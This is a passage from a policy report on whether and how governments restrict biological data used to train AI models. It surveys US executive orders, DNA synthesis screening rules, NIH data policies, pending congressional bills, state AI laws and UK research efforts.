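These institutions disagree about priorities but agree on several points. None of the proposals would close off most biological data, and those that restrict data or tools do so in tiers. NTI, RAND, EBRC and the Belfer Center all present their preferred measures as part of a larger set. Several also want public money for secure computing. Rivera would expand the Department of Energy's national laboratories to host risky models, NTI asks funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly, and Bloomfield and colleagues want a shared platform for restricted data. A government could build much of this infrastructure before deciding exactly which data or tools it should host.

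They also agree that someone needs to define capabilities of concern for biological tools more precisely. The National Academies have suggested examples, but Rivera wants federal agencies to develop detailed threat models and tests. The developers and database managers NTI interviewed mostly judged risks case by case with little guidance.

The debate has devoted far less effort to comparing the options. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier reports typically covered one measure or a small set, and they try to place the measures in a single framework. Even so, no estimate shows whether a dollar spent on controlling data would reduce risk more than a dollar spent on screening DNA or monitoring wastewater. Such an estimate would be hard to make because AI-assisted attacks are too rare to provide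 statistics.

The training of general-purpose models has also had little attention. NTI's risk levels apply to biological tools, and the data proposals mainly concern laboratory measurements and genetic sequences. Hardly anyone has proposed which textbooks, papers or web pages a company should leave out when it trains a model like Claude or GPT, or who should decide. The Belfer Center has called for transparency, which would reveal more about those choices but would not settle them.

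The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI agents can now choose and operate biological tools for their users. This raises a further problem for every system that depends on checking users, because an approved scientist could let an agent work with restricted data, and the identity check would establish only who owned the account. Some of NTI's interviewees thought an API with basic checks would help keep automated systems out, but scientists will increasingly want to use agents for legitimate work. Access rules will then have to specify which agents may handle the data and where they may run. Neither NTI's levels for tools nor the proposed levels for data do this yet.

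## How far has the US executive branch gone?

A 2023 executive order called for two inquiries into whether the government's own biological data could help train a dangerous AI model. The next president revoked the order. The rules the White House issued in 2026 carry heavier penalties, but they apply to laboratory experiments and DNA purchases and do not require anyone to leave biological data out of training.

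### The 2023 order and the government's own data

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science. The study had to consider "the national security implications of the use of data and datasets" in training generative AI, especially data "associated with pathogens and omics studies". Omics studies measure all of an organism's genes, proteins or similar molecules at once.

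The request covered data that the government hosts, generates, pays for or owns, including public databases such as GenBank and the results of federal grants. The government also asked for recommendations on reducing the risks. Commissioning this research was the second stage of government action.

A less noticed part of the order went further by directing the Chief Data Officers Council, a committee of officials who manage data at federal agencies, to write guidelines for security reviews of government data. Agencies would then have 180 days to review every dataset in their inventories and address the most serious risks that releasing the data could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order gave AI training as an example of how that might happen. It also warned that datasets that are harmless alone could be dangerous in combination, which is a problem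 for any scheme that classifies datasets one at a time, including the Biosecurity Data Levels.

These reviews could have put some federal pathogen data behind access controls, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Agencies would have had until 22 January to finish them if the council had met its own deadline of 26 July 2024. In its review of 2024, the CDO Council (2024) reported that it had drafted "initial AI Security Guidelines" and sent them to the White House budget office for further action. These were probably the guidelines that the order required, although the council did not say so. If they were, they were still waiting for approval when Trump revoked the order, and agencies may never have started their reviews.

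Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report to the government if they trained a model mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, one thousandth of the threshold for other models. This applied even to companies that took no public money, so it came close to the fifth stage, binding law. But it required only disclosure and did not restrict training data. The larger Evo 2 model would have exceeded the threshold about twentyfold, but its developers announced it a few weeks after the order was revoked.

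Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the work done under it. A second order that January directed officials to look for earlier actions that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The National Academies still published their study in March 2025.

Many of the officials who might have acted on the study did not stay in their jobs. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* relayed a Washington Post report that a team of about 30 people was working on biosecurity by the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, whose director was one of the study's intended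 recipients, and reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### What the National Academies advised

The 2025 study *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as individual molecules, but that none could design a new virus, partly because suitable training data was scarce. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, the National Academies treated the availability of data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. The government could get some warning of a dangerous ability before any model has it by watching which datasets people are building.

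The committee therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy. If someone collects a dataset that might give models a new ability, agencies should watch for that ability, and if a model gains it, they should watch for what people produce with it. For example, a large new dataset linking viral genomes to measured transmissibility should prompt agencies to start testing whether models can predict transmissibility.

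This is in effect an argument against broad restriction. Most biological data will never make a dangerous ability plausible, so an official following the strategy would have no reason to restrict them. The order had also called for an examination of how AI could reduce biological risks, and a broad rule would close the databases whose data help models design vaccines or spot outbreaks.

Like the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, the strategy concentrates on a few datasets and what a model could learn from them. The National Academies would have agencies monitor a worrying dataset and respond to what they find, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would classify it before anyone collects it. Waiting lets officials base restrictions on evidence, which makes sense if models take years to exploit new data, but it works badly if the data are already public by the time officials learn from a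 model that they are dangerous.

The study's findings also became outdated quickly. Within months of its publication, researchers had used a biological AI model to generate the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. An early-warning system has to keep up with such results, which requires permanent staff who understand both AI and virology, but the government had just lost much of its biosecurity staff.

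### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration accepted that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens (quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*). Its main remedy was nucleic acid synthesis screening. It called for institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. It also called for the government to test AI models for national security risks. The White House's research priorities for the 2027 budget also included screening, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

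On training data, the plan mostly went in the opposite direction. It treated high-quality scientific data as a national asset and called for minimum quality standards for biological and other data used to train models. It also called for federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets their AI models used, and proposed secure computing environments where researchers could use restricted federal data. These environments could also host hazardous pathogen data, although the plan did not propose them for that purpose.

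The plan is a set of instructions and recommendations to federal agencies, so it comes closest to the third stage, guidance. It created no duties for anyone outside government until agencies acted on it.

The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025, with biotechnology among its priorities. Its founding order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific datasets, AI models and supercomputers. It requires vetting of outside users, cybersecurity standards, and compliance with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. These terms could keep unvetted people away from sensitive datasets, but they set no separate level of protection for pathogen data and identify no capabilities of concern.

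The Mission is still a promising place to introduce data controls, because the government decides which datasets go on the platform and partners must accept its terms to use them. A rule on functional data would probably not require a new law.

### An order about laboratory research

The two biosecurity policies of 2026 stem from Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which concerns gain-of-function experiments and does not mention AI. Trump signed it on 5 May 2025, accusing the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of funding research in China. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to replace the existing framework for DNA screening and 120 days to replace the policy on high-risk research.

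Two days after the order, the NIH issued a notice refusing new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and saying it intended to suspend ongoing funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. This was the fourth stage, setting funding conditions. For privately funded research, the order asked for a national strategy within 180 days, along with a proposal for any legislation needed to carry it out. In July 2026 the government was still assigning the problem of privately funded research to a working group.

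The order's effect on AI training data is indirect but potentially large. It covers experiments that make an agent more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity, and Bloomfield and colleagues want data on these same traits to have their highest level of protection. If funders refuse to pay for such experiments, laboratories will produce fewer measurements of enhanced viruses, leaving less of the most hazardous data for models to learn from. A ban on creating data is also harder to get around than a filter, because no one can download data that was never created.

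It would not cover studies that measure the traits of natural variants without enhancing them. It also affects only new experiments, so earlier results stay in the literature.

### The July 2026 policy and computational research

The U.S. government published its replacement policy on high-risk research on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Applicants for federal life-science funds must state in writing whether their work is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that could become so must go to a single national review body, which recommends whether an agency may fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from applicants who said their work was neither. An institution can lose its current funding for violations and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

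Purely computational research stays exempt unless it takes place in a country of concern, or outside the United States under a listed institution or person.

For computational work, the prohibition depends on who does the research and where, not on what the training data contains. An American university could use a federal grant to train a model on published measurements of how viruses evade immunity, then post the parameters online, without violating the prohibition. If the same grant paid a laboratory in a country of concern to train the same model, the funding would be unlawful under the policy even if the model could do nothing dangerous. Because people anywhere can download an open-weight model, a rule based on who trains it and where offers little protection against its misuse.

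The earlier policy, from 2024, included recommendations on the risks of computational work, as *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* notes. It encouraged institutions to oversee research that could produce models capable of directly enabling the design of dangerous agents. This guidance carried no penalty and did not cover training data as such. The new policy has no equivalent recommendation, so the government now asks for slightly less on computation than it did in 2024, although it has become much stricter about laboratory work.

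The policy does not explain the exemption. Its rules take effect once a researcher proposes to make a designed agent, but someone who downloaded a model to cause harm would not apply for federal money.

#### Controls on information

Other parts of the policy come closer to controlling data than the exemption suggests. Applicants must consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones, and significant consequences for society can include an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. Researchers whose work could become dangerous gain-of-function research must also write a risk mitigation plan, which may cover cybersecurity, technology transfers, advance notice to journals and other ways of managing how they share information.

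An agency that funds such a project must make the plan a condition of the grant. It could therefore already require a laboratory to keep its most sensitive measurements in a restricted database and bar users of that data from publishing models trained on it. This would achieve part of what the proposed data levels are meant to achieve at the fourth stage, without waiting for Congress.

However, the policy doesn't require this, so reviewers would have to think of it case by case. The policy lists more than a dozen fields of expertise for the national review body, including cybersecurity and law enforcement but not AI, though the body may add others. A panel of virologists and security officials might see the danger in an experiment but miss the value of its results as training data. The policy also stresses the importance of sharing life-science results, which could make agencies reluctant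 to restrict data.

#### The group on AI and biology

The policy's only new measure on AI is a promise that OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, including in silico research. The group has no power under the policy to approve research, restrict data or recommend rules, so Nextgov overstated its role by describing it as a new oversight body. The policy also doesn't specify the group's members, set a date for its first meeting or require it to report. By contrast, it required the government to set up the national review body within 90 days and requires that body to report publicly every year.

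Any findings by the group have yet to appear in accounts of federal policy. The Congressional Research Service, reviewing AI and biosecurity for Congress on 16 November 2026, explained how the policy treats computational research but mentioned no report from the group. As long as the group only monitors, it belongs at the first stage, hearing evidence. It would be well suited to carry out the National Academies' if-then strategy, which needs someone to track new datasets and test what models can do with them. OSTP could assign it that work without a new executive order.

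Officials are also hearing evidence informally. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting on biodefence in July 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post, and has since held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". These meetings give officials information that outsiders lack, but much of it comes from a company with a commercial interest in their decisions.

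The rest of the July policy is still taking effect. One passage gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, but another gives them 180 days, which would be 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until 16 January to set up their own review committees. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology. It could use that review to revisit the exemption for computational work, but AI can change a lot in four years.

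### Why the screening policy binds suppliers and buyers

The executive branch has developed DNA screening further than any other AI-related biosecurity measure. Biden's order asked for screening, citing the risk that AI might increase the misuse of synthetic DNA, and OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, describes the framework as a condition of federal life-science funding. Executive Order 14292 then ordered a revision of the framework.

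Screening survived the change of president, although much of Biden's AI policy did not. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's momentum partly to bipartisan support on national security grounds and partly to an industry that wanted formal requirements. No comparable industry supports controls on training data. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, but neither company asked for restrictions on data in its main policy document that year.

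The White House issued the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers check who the customer is and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified. They report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI and keep their records for at least eight years.

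The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The requirements take full effect in October 2027. The main advance is verification, since the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screeners can be fooled.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, and not necessarily the developers of AI models or biological design tools. This is partly because the order behind the policy directed OSTP to write rules only on buying synthetic DNA. The government also has effective leverage in this market, because it can tell grant recipients which suppliers to use, and suppliers that want their business then have to get certified.

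Rules on DNA orders are easier to enforce than rules on training data would be, because each order has a seller, a buyer and a sequence to check. A training run may draw on millions of records from many sources, and the finished model includes no list of what it learned.

Agencies could apply the same leverage to some AI developers. They could require grant recipients to use only biological models whose developers had met standards on training data, much as they now require certified DNA. The November policy doesn't include such a requirement, which would be harder to justify than screening because there are no agreed standards to certify and many of the developers are academics who depend on grants.

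#### What screening leaves out

The policy applies only where there is federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although its text encourages wider use. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening, and it wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. Hopkins suggests that requirements for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen too.

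Experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps. 王 (2026) quotes several of them in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that orders shorter than 50 nucleotides are not screened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

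Screening also doesn't limit the biological knowledge a model contains. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that AI could design sequences that current screening tools would miss. Better models could therefore make screening harder, which gives the government a reason to care about training data even if it prefers to control materials.

### NIH data rules and NIST guidance

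The NIH already restricts access to some biological data, mainly to protect patients and keep the data from foreign rivals. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* mentions a measure of 2 April 2025 that blocked countries of concern from accessing American research data. It closed the NIH's controlled-access repositories to institutions in China, Russia and several other countries. Those repositories mostly hold data about people, such as genomes and health records. The NIH also runs GenBank, which holds viral sequences and is open to anyone.

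The NIH has come closest to a rule on AI training with a 2025 notice on human genomic data. It restricts how approved users may share generative models trained on controlled-access genomes, because a model can reveal parts of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise propose that limits on hazardous pathogen data also apply to models trained on it. The NIH could use its grants to extend this principle from privacy to functional data. It would then have to judge harm by what a model can do, even if the model reveals none of its training data, rather than by whether someone could recover an individual's record from it.

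NIST has approached the subject mainly through DNA screening. Through its programme *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, it works with suppliers and others to improve screening standards and, according to the Congressional Research Service, looks for ways to reduce risks from AI design tools. In October 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute asked the public for views on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. This request was a preliminary step and did not set any standard for what such models should be trained on.

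NIST's screening work creates a data problem because someone else could use a list of sequences of concern, meant for screeners, to learn which sequences matter. Biden anticipated this in his order by asking NIST to develop best practices, including access controls, for managing such databases. NIST will now maintain the national list, so it will have to decide who may see hazardous sequence data and on what terms. If developers ask to train better screening models on those data, NIST will also have to decide what happens to the models.

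## What have Congress and the states done?

Congress has heard arguments for restricting pathogen data because of what AI models could learn from it, but most of the bills that followed would make biological data easier to train on. Some would also keep the data from foreign rivals. Only one bill has wording that officials could use to withhold data because of what a model might learn, and it doesn't clearly require them to do so. State laws require AI developers to disclose more about their models but don't stop them from training on hazardous biological data.

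### What Pannu asked for

In written testimony for a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 17 December 2025 (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*), Pannu (2025) asked Congress to protect a "narrow band" of new and sensitive pathogen data. The main example was comprehensive functional data on pandemic pathogens. Pannu warned that, without controls, someone could obtain such data anonymously and train a model on them.

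Pannu wanted Congress to direct OSTP, the White House science office, to write a standard framework for access to biological data, and offered the five Biosecurity Data Levels as a preliminary version. Pannu also suggested an existing Department of Energy cloud system as a possible template for the trusted research environments that would hold the most sensitive data.

This request was more modest than the proposal by Bloomfield, Pannu and their colleagues for an independent Pathogen Data Board. OSTP already exists, so it could start sooner than a new board, but it answers to the president and has a poor record on deadlines. In the same testimony, Pannu complained that its new rules on DNA screening were well overdue.

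Pannu also asked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to have authority to define capabilities of concern for biological models and to revise the definitions at least every six months. Pannu wanted DNA screening to be mandatory and the NIH to update its biosafety guidelines, which assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change. A model may instead propose changes based on anything in its training data, and the guidelines do not make clear when a human expert should review the model's proposals.

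Government action began with the hearing, which gathered evidence. Pannu also urged Congress to advance a planned "Web of Biological Data" with tiered access. Six months later, lawmakers introduced a bill to create it, but the bill's main purpose differed from Pannu's.

### Biological data as a national resource

The plan for the Web came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that advises Congress. Its members include senators, representatives and outside experts, and its chair, Senator Todd Young, introduced three of the bills discussed below. In April 2025 the commission concluded that the United States must treat biological data as a strategic national resource.

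Its reasoning is mostly about competition with China. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) argues that China collects public data worldwide while closing its own datasets to outsiders, and that the United States has no coordinated approach. Pannu told the subcommittee that the commission had also endorsed security controls on data that are especially open to misuse with AI. But the commission's announcement of the Web bill emphasises faster research, privacy and protection from the Chinese government.

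Lawmakers often describe all of this as "securing" biological data, which hides a difference between three aims:

- **Opening data** means making more of it available, in formats that suit AI training.
- **Securing data against foreign access** means excluding users because of the country they come from or work for.
- **Restricting data because of what an AI could learn** means limiting access to particular datasets for everyone, including Americans.

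Suppose an American university asks for measurements of how well different flu variants spread. An open-data law would help the university get them, and a law against foreign access would not stop it. Only a restriction based on what a model could learn from the measurements would require someone to ask what the university planned to train and whether it would publish the result.

### The Web of Biological Data Act

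The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would have the Department of Energy pay a national laboratory to build a single entry point to biological data, especially government-funded data. The data would have to be of a quality and format suitable for training AI models. The bill would authorise $500 million over about five years. The House of Representatives has a nearly identical version.

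The bill also aims to secure data against foreign access. An initial version, due within two years, would have to limit access for "adversarial countries" and for countries that do not share their data in return.

The bill would allow, but not explicitly require, officials to restrict data because of what an AI could learn from it. Within five years, the full Web would need "tiered safeguards related to the sensitivity of data to prevent misuse of data". An official could use that clause to put measurements of viral transmissibility in a highly protected tier. But the bill does not define "misuse" or "sensitivity" or mention pathogens, so another official could reasonably conclude that the clause concerns patient privacy, which the bill does mention.

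The people running the project might not see it as a biosecurity measure either. An advisory board would oversee the project and make sure it "maximizes the usability" of biological datasets. Only one of the board's twelve members would have to be an expert on biosecurity research. The laboratory would have to consult agencies with biosecurity expertise, but the bill doesn't let them decide which data belong in which tier.

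The tiers would also protect only data that people could not get elsewhere. The Web would host its own data and link to existing federal databases, but the bill does not require those databases to restrict access. A viral sequence in GenBank would stay public whatever tier the Web gave it. The tiers could better protect new data that no other federal database holds, because the Web might be the only host. If Congress wanted to adopt something like the Biosecurity Data Levels without creating a new agency, it could add a definition of hazardous pathogen data to this bill and name someone to apply it.

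### Making data ready for AI

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) is the bill that most plainly aims to open up data. It would give NIST two years to define what makes a biological dataset "artificial intelligence-ready" and to write standards for producing one. Each funding agency would then require grant recipients with qualifying research to meet those standards. NIST would also set up a public database where agencies could publish the results.

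This funding condition would make data easier to use for AI training, whereas the proposed data levels would restrict it. A laboratory with a large enough grant to measure how a virus evades immunity might have to format its results for AI training. The bill would not force the agency funding the laboratory to publish those results, and it calls for cybersecurity frameworks. NIST's director could also declare that a dataset was not AI-ready even if it met the definition. The director might be able to use that power to exempt hazardous data, but the bill does not state the power's purpose, and relabelling a dataset would not stop anyone from training on it.

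The bill would require NIST to compile and publish an inventory of existing biological datasets from federally funded biotechnology research. Officials would need a list like this to find the few datasets that might give models a dangerous ability, but it would also help anyone else looking for them.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's fact sheet, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026), presents combining datasets that are "greater than the sum of their parts" as a benefit. President Biden's 2023 order treated the same property as a danger. Combining datasets can be both beneficial and dangerous, but the bill provides only for the benefits.

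Two other bills that the commission supports would produce new data. One would sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and microbes on public land. The other would create a national network of automated laboratories to generate data for research and AI training. These laboratories could make functional data much cheaper, so their rules on which experiments to accept may matter more for biosecurity than any database's rules.

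The U.S. House of Representatives' *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026), or SCALE Biology Act, is mainly about measurement. It would provide $348 million over five years for a NIST programme to make biological data more accurate and easier to combine. NIST would also support voluntary technical standards that address biosafety and biosecurity concerns. The bill's one sentence on security would require NIST's director to protect sensitive information "as appropriate".

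### A broader AI bill

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would open many kinds of government data. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would identify 20 federally funded datasets as priorities for training and evaluating AI. Officials could not share data with countries whose conduct they judged harmful to American security.

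Two provisions of the bill come close to addressing what an AI could learn. When choosing which datasets to improve and release, OSTP would have to consider national security threats from releasing them. CAISI, which the bill would establish in law, would examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop biological and other threats, and would help write voluntary standards, including for training data. This falls well short of what Pannu requested. The bill gives CAISI no new enforcement power and does not ask it to define capabilities of concern for biological models.

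Congress Docket's *Biological Intellectual Property Protection Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Senate bill whose only purpose is to restrict the export of sensitive information on synthetic biology to "foreign entities of concern". Such export rules would do little to keep foreigners from obtaining a dataset that an American laboratory had already published.

### Mandatory DNA screening

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the strongest of the biology bills, though it has none of the three aims for data. It would require everyone who sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to screen orders and customers. It would apply whether or not the buyer had federal funding, which would close the main gap in the White House's November 2026 policy. The government could sue individuals who broke the law for up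 to $500,000 and organisations for up to $750,000. If passed, the bill would reach the fifth stage, binding law.

The bill would also require a way to detect split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers. Random tests would check whether suppliers were screening orders. NIST would research models that predict what a sequence does, but the bill does not cover who else could use those models or the functional data behind them.

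A less prominent part of the bill could still lead to data controls. OSTP would have 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and plan improvements, and its report would have to recommend any new powers the government needed. These could include powers over pathogen data. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to the biotechnology commission's recommendation to reform this oversight.

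The bill has unusually broad support. The office of Senator Tom Cotton, one of its two sponsors, lists endorsements from the commission, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and several makers of synthetic DNA. The June 2026 open letter asked Congress to require screening of both orders and equipment. Its signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, life scientists, biotechnology developers and some members of the DNA suppliers' industry group, the Congressional Research Service reports. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since they would no longer lose business to those that don't.

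### A study that could cover information

The U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026) would commission research, which is the second stage. The government updates an assessment of biological threats every two years, and the bill would require the next update to analyse the risks of engineering biology and propose detailed legislation to address them. The bill defines those risks to include the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" as well as materials, so the study could consider whether to restrict training data, though the bill mentions neither data nor AI.

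The bill would also require the government to consult life scientists who had received no federal grant or contract in the previous five years. Funding conditions do not apply to these researchers, so they could help such a study by explaining how a binding rule on pathogen data would affect private laboratories.

### The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's endorsements

The FRONTIER Act would regulate AI developers. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* lists the bill's main requirements as public information about models, risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model helping someone create weapons, according to BillTrack50. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

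None of these requirements restricts what a developer may train on. An auditor could check a company's data filtering only if the company had promised it in its risk plan. The heaviest duties also depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI, so they would not cover the academic teams that build many biological models.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for independent evaluators, along with the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the SCALE Biology Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that the company had never supported a federal mandate for outsiders to assess AI developers. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) quotes the company's position that the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the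 threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses.

That is a generous description of the three biology bills. They might help indirectly, by giving scientists better data for designing vaccines or supporting biosecurity standards, and the Web's access tiers could protect some hazardous data. But all three would mainly improve the supply of biological data, which an AI company has an interest in using. The endorsements are stronger evidence that OpenAI accepts outside audits than that it wants limits on training data.

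### Where the bills stand

The table lists the main bills in order of introduction. None had become law by mid-November 2026.

| Bill | Main aim for biological data | Introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | None; regulates DNA orders | 29 January |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Open data; secure them against foreign access | 26 February |
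| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Open data | 12 March (Senate) |
| Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) | None; studies risks, including misuse of information | 21 April |
| SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | Open data, by improving their quality | 21 May |
| Web of Biological Data Act (S. 4770, H.R. 9307) | Open data; secure them against foreign access; possibly restrict hazardous data | 11 June |
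| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None; oversees AI developers | 23 July |

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Congress sometimes passes smaller bills by attaching them to its annual defence act. The Engineering Biology Readiness Act ties one of its dates to the 2027 defence act, so its sponsors may have had that route in mind.

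Starting again would let sponsors clarify what they mean by misuse. The Web bill would need only a few more sentences to cover hazardous pathogen data explicitly, but it might then lose support from scientists and companies that like it because it promises more data. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress may keep leaving the subject to the executive branch and confine itself to oversight.

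### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best-known state laws on advanced AI. They require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including AI help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. A developer could filter biology out of its training data as part of its safety plan, but neither law requires this.

Another California law, AB 2013, addresses training data more directly by requiring developers to publish a summary of what they used. Outsiders might learn from the summary whether a general-purpose model was trained on protein or genome databases, which they now have to infer from tests like Tu's. The law does not limit what developers can train on, and a broad summary could easily omit the few datasets that matter for biosecurity.

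Congress may remove even this requirement. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page federal draft from June 2026, would stop states from legislating on how developers build advanced AI systems but let them regulate how people use those systems. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) cites a Roll Call report that the draft would override AB 2013. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the draft could also override three state laws on frontier developers. In return, the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

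The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules with a national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. A good reason to prefer one national rule is that a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them. But a rule on training data governs how developers build AI, so if Congress adopted the June draft's limits on the states without writing its own rule on hazardous biological data, no state could write one.

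## Have other governments gone further?

Since September 2024, China has had official guidance that AI developers should keep data on biological weapons out of training, which goes further than any American federal policy. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. European Union law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to reduce the risk that someone will use them to build a biological weapon, but developers can choose how. The United Kingdom has mainly contributed research. None of the three legally requires developers to leave hazardous biology out of training.

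### The United Kingdom

Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute helped run two of the most informative experiments on filtering, the *Deep Ignorance* study of language models and the October 2026 study of protein models. This work belongs to the second stage of government action, commissioning research. The government pays for evidence and publishes it, but developers don't have to act on it.

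Some of the institute's researchers have also promoted filtering in public. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced *Deep Ignorance*, Stephen Casper, a co-author from the institute, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is too strong. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that further training could reverse the filter cheaply.

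Britain would still have an advantage if it decided to regulate, because the institute employs people who can test trained models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models evidently think Britain hires such people better than Brussels does. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they credit the British institute's own recruiting team and its unusually high pay. They also point out that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The EU's AI Office does, but in mid-2025 it had too few experts, and they wanted it to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

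#### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's newest investment in AI and biology is meant to strengthen defences, not to restrict data. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an independent non-profit organisation to develop AI tools against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the organisation's backing at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing services rather than cash. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

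The lab's mission is to help Britain "understand, prevent, detect and respond to" biological threats. It will focus first on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will contribute models and expertise.

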